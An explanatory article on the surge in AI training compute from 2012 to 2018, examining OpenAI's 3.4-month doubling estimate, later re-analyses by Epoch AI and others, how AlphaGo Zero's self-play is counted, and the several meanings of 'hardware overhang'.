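# The 2012–2018 surge in AI training compute and the hardware overhang explanation

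## What do training compute, doubling time and hardware overhang mean?

Between 2012 and 2018, the amount of computation used to train the largest artificial intelligence models grew about tenfold every year, while chip performance took about two years to double. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the analysis that drew attention to the trend, put the total increase since 2012 at more than 300,000 times. A two-year doubling time would have produced only a 7-fold increase. The analysis's figure covers the period from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on two graphics chips, to AlphaGo Zero, the system with which Google's DeepMind mastered the board game Go in 2017.

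Better chips can account for only a small part of that. One explanation for the rest is that early deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) used a tiny fraction of the computing power that already existed, so the surge was a one-time catch-up. Such untapped computing power is usually called a hardware overhang. The explanation depends heavily on what counts as untapped, and writers on AI have used "overhang" for several quite different things.

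### Measuring a training run

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In a training run, a computer feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the results are good enough. Each example requires a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error. According to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the two together take about three times as many as a forward pass alone. After training, the weights stay fixed. Using the trained model, which is called inference, also takes computing power, but this does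 not count towards training compute.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. A single such operation, on numbers with a fractional part, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, is a rate, the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Because the totals are enormous, OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

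Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. It usually counts only the run that produced the final version, not failed attempts or small trials. OpenAI preferred this figure to the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre because it thought training compute was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Training compute was also much smaller than the total amount of computing AI developers did, since from 2012 to 2018 only so many chips could usefully work on one model at the same time, and any hardware overhang would have been part of that difference.

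When the hardware is known, four quantities give the total:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Speed here means the manufacturer's listed maximum. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips often sit idle until memory delivers the next numbers or other chips finish their part of the work. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large runs spread over many chips.

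AlexNet trained for between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI took 5.5 days and assumed a utilisation of 33%, which gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Training compute can also be estimated by counting operations. Training used 1.2 million images, each processed 90 times, and a forward pass on one image took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs. Multiplying these together, then doubling the result (a pair is two operations) and tripling it to include the backward pass, gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The two estimates differ by less than 10%, well within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for in its estimates generally.

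A run 300,000 times larger comes to roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days. AlexNet's two chips would have needed about 4,500 years for it.

The identity also shows where growth on that scale can come from. Utilisation starts at about a third and cannot exceed one, so it can contribute at most a factor of three. Training time is limited because nobody wants to wait years for a result. The rest of the growth has to come from faster chips and more of them.

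### Graphics chips

The chip in question is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once, so a GPU has many small arithmetic units that work in parallel. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few powerful units that work through instructions largely in order. Neural networks suit the GPU because most of the multiplications inside a layer do not depend on one another's results. The textbook chapter *AI Acceleration* contrasts the "massive parallelism" of machine learning with the sequential execution that conventional CPUs were designed for.

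Training a model on many GPUs is harder than training it on one. The calculations within a training step can run in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence, and Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* points out that every GPU has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. A thousand chips in separate computers therefore can't replace a thousand chips joined by fast connections and software that coordinates them. Any estimate of how much computing power stood idle in 2012 has to account for those connections and software as well as the number of chips.

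The two-year figure comes from Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which people often apply loosely to computing speed as well. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* measured speed directly and found that it doubled about every 2.3 years. The chips that researchers used improved at about the same rate. In Epoch AI's sample of published work, their average top speed rose from 1.58 trillion FLOP/s in 2012 to 9.37 trillion in 2018, a factor of six.

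Those speeds are for 32-bit numbers. Chips run faster on less precise ones, and by 2018 the average for 16-bit arithmetic was 110 trillion FLOP/s. A developer who could make full use of the 16-bit format would have gained a factor of about 70 over 2012, still far short of 300,000.

### Doubling times

Some writers give growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly multiple. To convert one into the other, with the doubling time in months:

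growth per year = 2^(12 / doubling time)

The exponent is the number of doublings in a year. OpenAI's estimated doubling time of 3.4 months gives about 3.5 doublings a year, so the annual growth factor is 2^3.5, or between 11 and 12.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | about 205,000 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 100,000 times |
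| 5.2 months | 5 times | about 3,000 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |

Small differences in the first column become large ones in the last. Doubling times of 3.4 and 3.6 months differ by less than a week, yet after five years the faster trend is ahead by a factor of two. A doubling time of 5.2 months is still very fast, but over five years it yields about a seventieth of the growth that 3.4 months does.

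Dividing yearly growth multiples separates the sources of growth. If training compute grows 10-fold a year and chip speed grows 1.4-fold, then increases in the number of chips, the length of training runs and utilisation must together supply the remaining factor of about 7 each year. Any account of the surge must explain where that factor came from and why it was available year after year.

### The meanings of "hardware overhang"

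The term "hardware overhang" comes from an older debate about how quickly machines might go from human-level to far greater intelligence. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* devotes a chapter to the question. According to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 6*, one of the chapter's points is that a project that reached human level might then grow by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) just by buying more hardware.

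Many people still cite the definition in *Hardware overhang* (2018) by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Under this definition, an overhang exists if the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software. Many others would then follow the first powerful system almost at once. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. More recently, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) argues that the hardware needed to train a model of human-level generality could run millions of copies of it.

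The second sense of "overhang" concerns training AI systems rather than running them. There is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed this as the best candidate for a standard definition. Later that year, Zach Stein-Perlman used a similar definition in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* to ask what would happen if a government capped training runs and then lifted the cap. If the largest run so far took 10^25 FLOP and a developer could promptly carry out one of 10^27, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude.

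The surge of 2012 to 2018 involved an overhang in this second sense. Researchers in 2012 had a method that improved with more computation, but their training runs used very little of it. Nobody had software for powerful AI that lacked only machines to run on, as the first sense would require.

The LessWrong post was mainly a fair complaint that people use "hardware overhang" inconsistently. Its author had asked some friends what the term meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim is uninformative unless one specifies the methods. Some commenters disagreed. One thought it well worth asking whether the field was an insight or two away from building such an AI on a much smaller budget than the largest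 existing runs. Another listed seven things they used the term for, including the chance that a small group far from the leading laboratories makes a breakthrough and the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. The post's author advised avoiding the term or defining it on every use.

Even the second sense needs a further division, because "could quickly scale up" covers two different situations.

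### Unused capacity and unused budget

Unused capacity means chips that already exist and could be switched to training. Suppose a company owns 10,000 GPUs, uses nearly all of them to serve customers, and trains its largest model on ten. It could train on a thousand times as many next month by taking them off other work, if its software could run on that many. Unused budget means money that a company could spend on larger training runs but doesn't. Suppose another company owns ten GPUs, trains on all of them, and earns a billion dollars a year in profit. It has no other chips to switch to training, but it could pay for a far larger run if its managers saw a reason to.

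OpenAI considered both capacity and budget in 2018 when it argued that the trend might continue. Most of the computing power then devoted to neural networks went to inference, so companies could ["repurpose or afford to purchase"] much larger fleets of chips for training.

Andy Jones distinguished between the two in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a July 2020 essay about GPT-3, OpenAI's newly released large language model. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, so Jones considered a billion-dollar model "entirely plausible right now". Their budgets could cover a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's, perhaps 1,000 times. The supply of chips looked tighter. GPT-3's hardware came to about 1% of what the chipmaker Nvidia sold to data centres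 in a quarter, so one company scaling up a hundredfold would need a whole quarter's sales, and several doing so at once could exhaust the supply. Jones thought manufacturers would struggle to raise production within months.

Unused budget and unused capacity can overlap, as when a company uses its unused budget to rent a cloud provider's idle GPUs. But worldwide, training is limited to chips that have already been made, and a sudden rush of buyers mostly raises their price.

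Spending more on training may also yield less than expected. AI Impacts described two extreme cases. In one, developers can efficiently turn large sums into training compute and get a correspondingly better model. In the other, spending on runs much larger than any before brings almost no benefit. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not claim to know where. Idle chips raise the same doubt, because they are of little use for training until someone figures out how to make them work together.

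The amount left unused in 2012 can be measured as capacity or as budget. Measuring capacity means counting suitable chips and estimating how many of them a single run could have used. Measuring budget means estimating what a university or a technology company would have paid for a better neural network when few people expected much from one. Once the largest runs occupy most of the chips that developers can get, training compute can grow only as fast as factories add new chips and engineers improve them. The budget limit is reached when the next run costs more than anyone can justify, and it can shift quickly if a board of directors changes its mind.

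## How was the 3.4-month doubling measured, and does it hold up?

In OpenAI's May 2018 analysis, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems and plotted the estimates by date on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth looks like a straight line on such a chart, and the slope gives the doubling time. Their line of best fit had a doubling time of 3.43 months. The analysis originally rounded this up to 3.5, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), but now gives 3.4. When OpenAI later added older systems, it found much slower growth from 1959 to 2012, with a doubling time of about two years.

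The 3.4-month figure is based on only fifteen points, and the slope depends largely on three or four systems from 2016 and 2017 that lie far above the rest. Their compute is also the hardest to estimate, so most of the doubt about the figure concerns them.

### How OpenAI chose and measured the systems

OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of computation for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. The second condition matters most because it makes the result a trend in unusually large training runs, and research in general looked quite different. In an appendix, OpenAI listed recent results that had needed little computation. One was the Transformer of June 2017, the network design behind nearly all later language models, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, about 15 times as much as AlexNet. Measured between those two systems alone, the doubling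 time would be 14 months.

Most of the papers gave enough detail for Amodei and Hernandez to count operations. For the rest, they estimated compute from chip time, usually assuming the same 33% utilisation as for AlexNet, or 17% if the chips were CPUs. They used both methods whenever they could and in most cases checked the result with the papers' authors.

Throughout, each addition or multiplication counts as one operation at any numerical precision, so the extra operations a chip can perform by using less precise numbers count in full. An ensemble, in which developers train several models and combine their answers, counts as a single model.

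OpenAI published estimates for eleven of the 15 systems, here in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Task | Date | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Image recognition | mid-2012 | – | 0.0021 |
| AlexNet | Image recognition | September 2012 | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | Image recognition | November 2013 | – | 0.0062 |
| DQN | Atari video games | December 2013 | 0.000027 | – |
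| VGG | Image recognition | September 2014 | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | September 2014 | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | December 2015 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ResNet | Image recognition | December 2015 | 0.117 | – |
| Google's translation system | Translation | September 2016 | – | 79 |
| Xception | Image recognition | October 2016 | – | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing image-recognition networks | November 2016 | 22 | 31 |

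*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gave a figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, the largest of the 15. The remaining three were GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network; OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2; and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also played chess and shogi.

The two methods agree to within a factor of 1.5 for all five systems with both estimates. Even an error at the limit of the accuracy OpenAI aimed for would change the doubling time little, because compute grew so much. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high, the increase since AlexNet would fall from over 300,000-fold to a little over 100,000-fold. That is a drop from 18.3 doublings to 16.7, which would lengthen the doubling time only from 3.3 to 3.6 months. The choice of systems and of what to include in the count can change the doubling time considerably more.

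### Moving the end point

The 300,000-fold increase and the 3.4-month doubling time are at least consistent with each other. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, since 2^18 is roughly 262,000. AlexNet dates from the end of September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from the middle of October 2017, nearly 61 months later, so each doubling took about 3.3 months.

This calculation joins two points and ignores everything between them, so it is no substitute for a regression. It does make it easy to see how much depends on AlphaGo Zero. Keeping AlexNet as the start and changing only the end gives:

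| End point | Months after AlexNet | Petaflop/s-days | Growth since AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 61 | 1,860 | 320,000 times | 3.3 months |
| Google's translation system | 48 | 79 | 14,000 times | 3.5 months |
| Neural Architecture Search | 49 | 31 | 5,300 times | 4.0 months |
| Xception | 48 | 5.0 | 860 times | 4.9 months |

The last three systems came from Google and appeared within six weeks in the autumn of 2016. Yet the largest estimate of their training compute is 16 times the smallest, and the doubling time varies by nearly a month and a half depending on which system is the endpoint of the trend line.

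The translation figure supports the fast trend, but it relies on a large guess. OpenAI had hardware details for a run that took nine days on 96 GPUs, or about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. The production version used between 100 and 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times more computation. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. The doubling time from AlexNet would be 4.0 months at the low end of the range and 3.1 months at the high end. The guess was reasonable, but a point with a tenfold range is weak support for a trend reported to a tenth of a month.

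Neural Architecture Search raises a different problem because it trains many trial models, which the usual definition of training compute leaves out. In this method, a program proposes designs for a neural network, trains each one briefly, and uses the results to propose better designs. The 2016 version trained 12,800 networks, and OpenAI counted the computation for all of them. If Google's researchers had tried the same designs by hand, the count would have excluded nearly all of that computation as experimentation. Including it is defensible because the search was an automatic process with a single output, but AlexNet's figure includes no similar search.

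Xception has neither complication. Google trained it on 60 GPUs for 30 days, and the only assumption in the estimate is the utilisation. It also gives the slowest growth of the four.

A least-squares regression uses more of the evidence. Fitted to AlphaGo Zero and the eleven systems with published estimates, it gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to OpenAI's result for all 15 systems. Without AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time is 3.6 months. DQN, a game-playing network, affects the result nearly as much as AlphaGo Zero. It needed about 1/200 as much computation as AlexNet despite appearing more than a year later, so it lowers the early part of the line and makes the line steeper. Removing both AlphaGo Zero and DQN gives a doubling time of 4.1 months, and removing the translation system as well gives 4.6 months.

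The choice of AlexNet as the starting point matters less. AlexNet was not quite the largest training run of 2012. Epoch AI's table of notable models lists it at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and a July 2012 network for learning visual features at 6.0 × 10^17. A January 2013 language model used 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Measuring from that model to AlphaGo Zero, using OpenAI's compute figure for AlphaGo Zero, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with 3.3 months from AlexNet, so AlexNet was small for a landmark result but not small enough to create the trend.

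### A larger sample

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues repeated OpenAI's analysis with a larger dataset in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They included systems that advanced the state of the art and were also highly cited, historically important or in notable use. They had 31 models from the period between AlexNet and AlphaZero (December 2017), about twice as many as OpenAI. Training compute across these models doubled every 3.7 months.

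That result appears to support OpenAI's figure, but the uncertainty is wide. Sevilla and colleagues redrew their sample at random 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two and fitting a new line. The doubling time fell between 2.8 and 6.2 months in 95% of these trials, which corresponds to yearly growth ranging from 20-fold to less than fourfold. That interval easily includes OpenAI's figure, but it also includes growth at about a third of OpenAI's yearly rate.

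The fit was also loose. Release date accounted for only about half of the variation in the logarithm of training compute (R² = 0.48). Some of this scatter is unavoidable in a sample that includes both big corporate projects and influential academic papers. The sample isn't a fully independent check either, because Sevilla and colleagues followed OpenAI's estimation methods whenever a paper didn't report its training compute.

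They considered two readings of the data. In the first, there was a single trend, with compute doubling about every four months until December 2017 and about every five months afterwards. In the second, a separate group of much larger models split off from the main trend in late 2015, beginning with the first version of AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. If so, OpenAI's trend line runs from ordinary research projects in 2012 to exceptional corporate ones in 2017, and is steep partly because it jumps from one group to the other.

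Splitting the sample this way leaves 24 regular models between AlexNet and AlphaZero, whose training compute doubled every 4.5 months (interval 3.2 to 7.8). Training compute for the seven large-scale models doubled every 3.0 months (interval 2.1 to 3.5), but those models span little more than two years.

Sevilla and colleagues favoured the second reading because it fitted later events better and because they thought a sharp increase in funding explained the large models. Alex Lyzhov's *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) had already shown that the single fast trend did not continue after 2018. As for funding, Sevilla and colleagues cited a rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. Carey got the same number by pricing the final run at Google's public rental rates, but reckoned that Google's internal cost was probably a tenth of that, which would still be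 far more than the cost of running two graphics cards for a week.

The funding argument is plausible, but the boundary between the groups is not clear-cut. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction and listed 13 systems that could reasonably belong to either group, including Neural Architecture Search. Any sample sorted by size will yield a group of large models, so finding one proves little. The better evidence for two trends is that training compute for the regular models grew at almost the same pace after 2017 as before, with doubling times of 4.2 and 4.5 months.

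For the years of the surge itself, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A single trend gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, the regular models alone give 4.5, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The choice of reading matters much more for conclusions about the years after 2017.

### AlphaGo Zero and the cost of self-play

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's neural network on games of Go that the program played against itself, without using any human games. Before each move, the program looked ahead through possible continuations, running the network about 1,600 times to evaluate the positions it reached. In the longer of two training runs, it played 29 million games over about 40 days.

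Most of the computing power therefore went into producing games to learn from. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* works backwards from the number of games in the shorter, three-day run and estimates that self-play needed 1,595 machines with 6,380 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. AlexNet learned from photographs that people had already taken and labelled, and nobody converts that work into FLOP. So AlphaGo Zero's total includes the compute used to create its dataset, while AlexNet's covers only learning from a finished one.

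Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 7.5 petaflop/s-days. The older figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 250 times as much. The two sets of estimates are within a factor of two of each other for AlexNet, ResNet, Xception and most of the other systems on OpenAI's list, so the gap isn't part of a general downward revision. The main exception besides AlphaGo Zero is Seq2Seq, where Epoch AI's figure is about seven times higher.

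Some of that agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. For Google's translation system, Epoch AI lists 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is exactly what OpenAI's formula gives before rounding, including its guessed factor of 32, so Epoch AI probably reused that guess.

A 250-fold gap is too large to be an estimation error, since even the confidence band for speculative estimates in Epoch AI's documentation allows for a factor of only about 31 either way. More likely, the two figures count different things. The definition of training compute that accompanies the data in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* allows it to be calculated from either "GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates", which are adjustments to the network's weights. Both methods give the same result for AlexNet, because its GPUs spent their hours making those adjustments, but they differ for AlphaGo Zero because total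 chip time also includes self-play.

One can check this by counting operations. AlphaGo Zero's larger network had 40 blocks of two layers each, and judging a single board position took about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP. During training, DeepMind adjusted the weights using 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.3 billion positions. Each one costs the equivalent of three forward passes, so:

6.3 × 10^9 positions × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

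This matches the figure in Epoch AI's table. For self-play, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes an average of 211 moves per game, which gives:

29 × 10^6 games × 211 moves × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about twice the older total, which is within the accuracy OpenAI aimed for, and about 500 times the compute used to adjust the weights. So OpenAI's figure almost certainly included self-play and the current one leaves it out.

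The table may not treat all such systems alike. Epoch AI's documentation has no stated rule for self-play. The table lists AlphaGo Lee, the 2016 version that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, three times the figure for AlphaGo Zero. It seems more likely that this gap comes from a mixture of counting methods than that DeepMind cut its training compute by two-thirds for AlphaGo Zero, its most ambitious Go project yet.

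Excluding self-play compute reduces the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold and lengthens the doubling time between those two systems from 3.3 to 5.8 months. In the regression on twelve systems, the doubling time rises only from 3.3 to 3.9 months, because the other eleven points don't change. AlphaGo Zero would also no longer be the largest training run of its time, since Google's translation system, a year older, would be ten times larger.

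Whether to count self-play depends on the question. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring how much computation a network needs to learn from a given amount of data, but a measure of how much computing power a single project could use should include it, because DeepMind kept thousands of chips busy for weeks. The hardware overhang explanation is about how much a single project could use, which is a fair argument for keeping OpenAI's number.

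AlphaGo Zero's self-play is a poor guide to how many chips other projects could have used. Separate games do not depend on one another, so thousands of machines can play at once with little communication between them. Translation and image-recognition networks had no equivalent task to hand out, so their developers had to split up the training itself. AlphaGo Zero shows that a company in 2017 could devote a very large amount of hardware to one system if the work divided easily, but not that anyone could have trained an image-recognition network on the same scale.

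Later analysts have mostly treated the biggest AlphaGo systems as outliers. In the 2022 dataset, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times more computation than anything before it, and within the year AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as AlphaGo Master. Sevilla and colleagues cautioned against fitting trends to record-setting runs, since outliers tend to dominate them. When they did fit one for 2016 to 2022, leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raised the R² from 0.66 to 0.93. Game-playing systems followed no consistent trend in their data.

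Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* also excludes the two systems, on the grounds that most of their training compute went into simulating games, which is untypical of modern machine learning. It argues that including them would "single-handedly warp the trend" by making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. OpenAI's analysis was especially vulnerable to this distortion because AlphaGo Zero sits almost at the end of its trend line.

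### Growth without the disputed systems

A more cautious estimate can leave out self-play, automated searches and guessed multipliers, and compare AlexNet only with other image-recognition networks. Epoch AI's table has two large examples from the end of the period. JFT, a July 2017 project by Google and Carnegie Mellon University, used 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 1,800 times AlexNet's training compute and implies a doubling time of 5.3 months. A version of ResNeXt-101 from May 2018, the month OpenAI published its analysis, used 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 18,500 times as much as AlexNet, which implies a doubling time of 4.7 months.

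These are also two-point calculations, and two end points only ten months apart differ tenfold in size, so neither result is reliable alone. Both are close to the other results that avoid the disputed systems: 4.9 months from Xception, 4.6 from the regression without AlphaGo Zero, DQN and the translation system, and 4.5 from the regular models of Sevilla and colleagues. Many of the same systems appear in more than one of these calculations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be. Still, it is hard to find a defensible selection of systems that puts the doubling time for large training runs much above six months.

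A doubling time of 4.5 to 5.3 months means compute grew roughly five or six times a year, about half the tenfold growth that OpenAI reported. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of 20 or more, so the 300,000-fold figure is much more fragile than the doubling time. That figure correctly describes the growth between two particular systems under one way of counting, but it is a poor measure of how much ordinary training runs grew.

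Even with these uncertainties, training compute grew much faster than hardware improved. Compute rose 18,500-fold from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, while chips' 32-bit speed rose sixfold, leaving a factor of about 3,000 from other sources. Lower-precision arithmetic could supply perhaps another factor of ten, leaving a few hundredfold to explain. An overhang or a willingness to spend more could account for the rest, and neither explanation depends on how one counts AlphaGo Zero's games.

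Comparisons with later years are far more sensitive to that choice. If AlphaGo Zero's full total is taken as the 2017 peak, the starting point is so high that almost any later growth looks like a sharp slowdown. Lyzhov, who found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, used that starting point.

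## How fast has training compute grown since 2018?

Since 2018, the training compute of the largest models has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year. That is slower than in the years before, but how much slower depends heavily on which training runs one counts.

The sharpest estimate of the slowdown comes from Lyzhov, who added recent large projects to OpenAI's chart in 2021. Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times between 2015 and 2018. No run by then had come close to the old trend line. Lyzhov estimated that a run on that line would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. The factor of 100 looks too low, since doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero would have reached more than 1,000 times GPT-3's compute by early 2021.

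### How much of the stall comes from AlphaGo Zero

Training AlphaGo Zero took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017, including its self-play games. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. That is 1.9 times as much, or just under one doubling, so Lyzhov's finding is correct under OpenAI's counting method. But the finding depends almost entirely on comparing those two systems.

In Epoch AI's table of notable models, which gives AlphaGo Zero the much lower figure, the largest run up to May 2018 was ResNeXt-101, at 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 was 36 times larger, which is about five doublings in 25 months, or one every 4.8 months. This is almost exactly the pace from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101. The table also gives fewer than ten doublings before 2018. Its largest run at the start of 2015 was a language model called SNM-skip, at 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP, and ResNeXt-101 was about five doublings larger. SNM-skip was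 unusually large for its time, and starting from the next largest model gives seven doublings. The contrast of ten doublings to one therefore becomes roughly seven to five, or disappears.

Growth wasn't smooth in those years, though. Google's translation system had already reached 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP in September 2016, so ResNeXt-101 raised the record by only a third in 20 months. No run in the table beat ResNeXt-101 until September 2019, and within nine months of that came GPT-3. So there was a lull, but it started well before OpenAI published its analysis and ended before Lyzhov wrote. (Its first half depends on OpenAI's guess about how much data the translation system used.)

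### Fitting a straight line and a bent one

It is easy to get either a stall or a surge out of two end points, so a fit to many models is better evidence. Epoch AI's 2024 study used frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The simplest fit is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which assumes one growth rate for the whole period from 2010 to May 2024. The alternative is a line with a bend in it:

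log C = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

Here C is training compute, t is the date and t₀ is the date of the bend. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it, so a negative c means a slowdown. Epoch AI estimated t₀ from the data, requiring only that at least ten models fall on each side.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting c to zero makes it straight. Epoch AI therefore compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises each extra adjustable quantity and is better when lower. The straight line scored 222 and the bent line 201, a large difference by the usual conventions. Epoch AI also redrew the sample 1,000 times, and the bent line did better every time.

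The straight line gives growth of 5.3 times a year (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7). The bent line slows to 4.2 times a year (3.6 to 4.9) after a bend at about the start of 2018. The date of the bend is much less certain than its existence, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Both fits leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3 times a year.

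Epoch AI fitted a line to frontier models released before June 2020 and found that their training compute grew 6.9 times a year (5.9 to 8.0). That period includes more than two years after growth slowed, so growth before 2018 was probably a little faster. It was still well below the 11.5 times a year that OpenAI's doubling time implies.

I would not lean too hard on the exact shape.

 

The bent line is clearly better than the straight one on the information criterion, but only slightly better at prediction. When Epoch AI hid a tenth of the models at a time and predicted them from the rest, the mean squared error was 0.51 for the bent line and 0.53 for the straight one. A third fit, which lets the trend jump to a new level as well as change slope, scored 203 on the information criterion, nearly as good as the bent line. In that fit, compute later grows by a factor of 4.8 a year (3.8 to 6.0),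 an interval that includes the straight line's 5.3. The data therefore can't clearly distinguish a lasting slowdown from a one-off setback followed by growth at close to the old pace, though the lull before September 2019 would fit a setback.

The growth estimate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. Using the top five or top twenty models instead of the top ten barely changes it. But under Epoch AI's earlier rule, which selected models that were unusually large for their time, compute grew by a factor of 3.7 a year over the whole period. Epoch's 2022 analysis also used that rule, and found that compute for large models grew by a factor of only 2.3 a year between 2016 and 2022.

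In *Scaling AI*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) found a bend in an earlier version of the same data. Lohn kept every model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. A bent line fit better than a straight one by 32 points on the same criterion, and Lohn counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. This is a limited independent check because the data overlap and, under Lohn's rule, a single unusually large record raises the threshold for every later model. Epoch AI considers the rule more sensitive to outliers for that second reason.

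### Notable models did not slow down

Most notable models are well below the frontier, and their training compute shows no such bend. Epoch AI found that it grew 4.1 times a year (3.7 to 4.6) between 2010 and May 2024. A bent line fit better than a straight one in only 42% of the redrawn samples, and the best-fitting bent line bends upwards. Training compute for models released before June 2020 grew 3.2 times a year, so growth may have sped up since then. Epoch AI's regression on 428 notable models, with data to September 2025, gives 4.7 times a year.

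Growth in training compute slowed for the largest runs but not for projects hundreds of times smaller. In the 2010s, compute for the largest runs grew about twice as fast each year as compute for notable models in general. Since then, the two have grown at about the same rate.

### Language models catch up

Language models had their own surge in training compute from 2018 to 2020. In June 2018, OpenAI trained GPT-1, the first of its GPT series, with 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/480 of what ResNeXt-101 had used a month earlier. Two years later, GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1, the most of any model in Epoch AI's table at the time.

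Epoch AI found the same climb in the wider sample of notable language models, whose training compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year (7.4 to 12.2) between June 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and May 2024. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year (3.1 to 7.3) around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. Epoch AI interprets this to mean that language models started far below the largest runs in other fields, climbed quickly once they became popular, and slowed when they reached the overall frontier.

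That is plausible, but the starting point is low partly because of the chosen start date. Google's 2016 translation system was also a language model, and it was larger than anything else in the table that year. Epoch AI started its analysis in June 2017 because it had few earlier estimates and because the Transformer was a landmark. From the translation system to GPT-3, training compute for language models grew less than threefold a year. The faster growth was among Transformers, which started small and took about two years to overtake the older systems.

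Lohn uses the GPT series as an example of the slowdown. The gap between successive models went from about 250 days to 500 and then to 1,000, while each model used roughly 70 to 160 times as much compute as the one before, so yearly growth fell steeply. Much of that fall is what one would expect from a series that had caught up with the frontier, since GPT-1 and GPT-2 were well below it. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, when the series was at the frontier, compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year.

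### The largest runs up to late 2026

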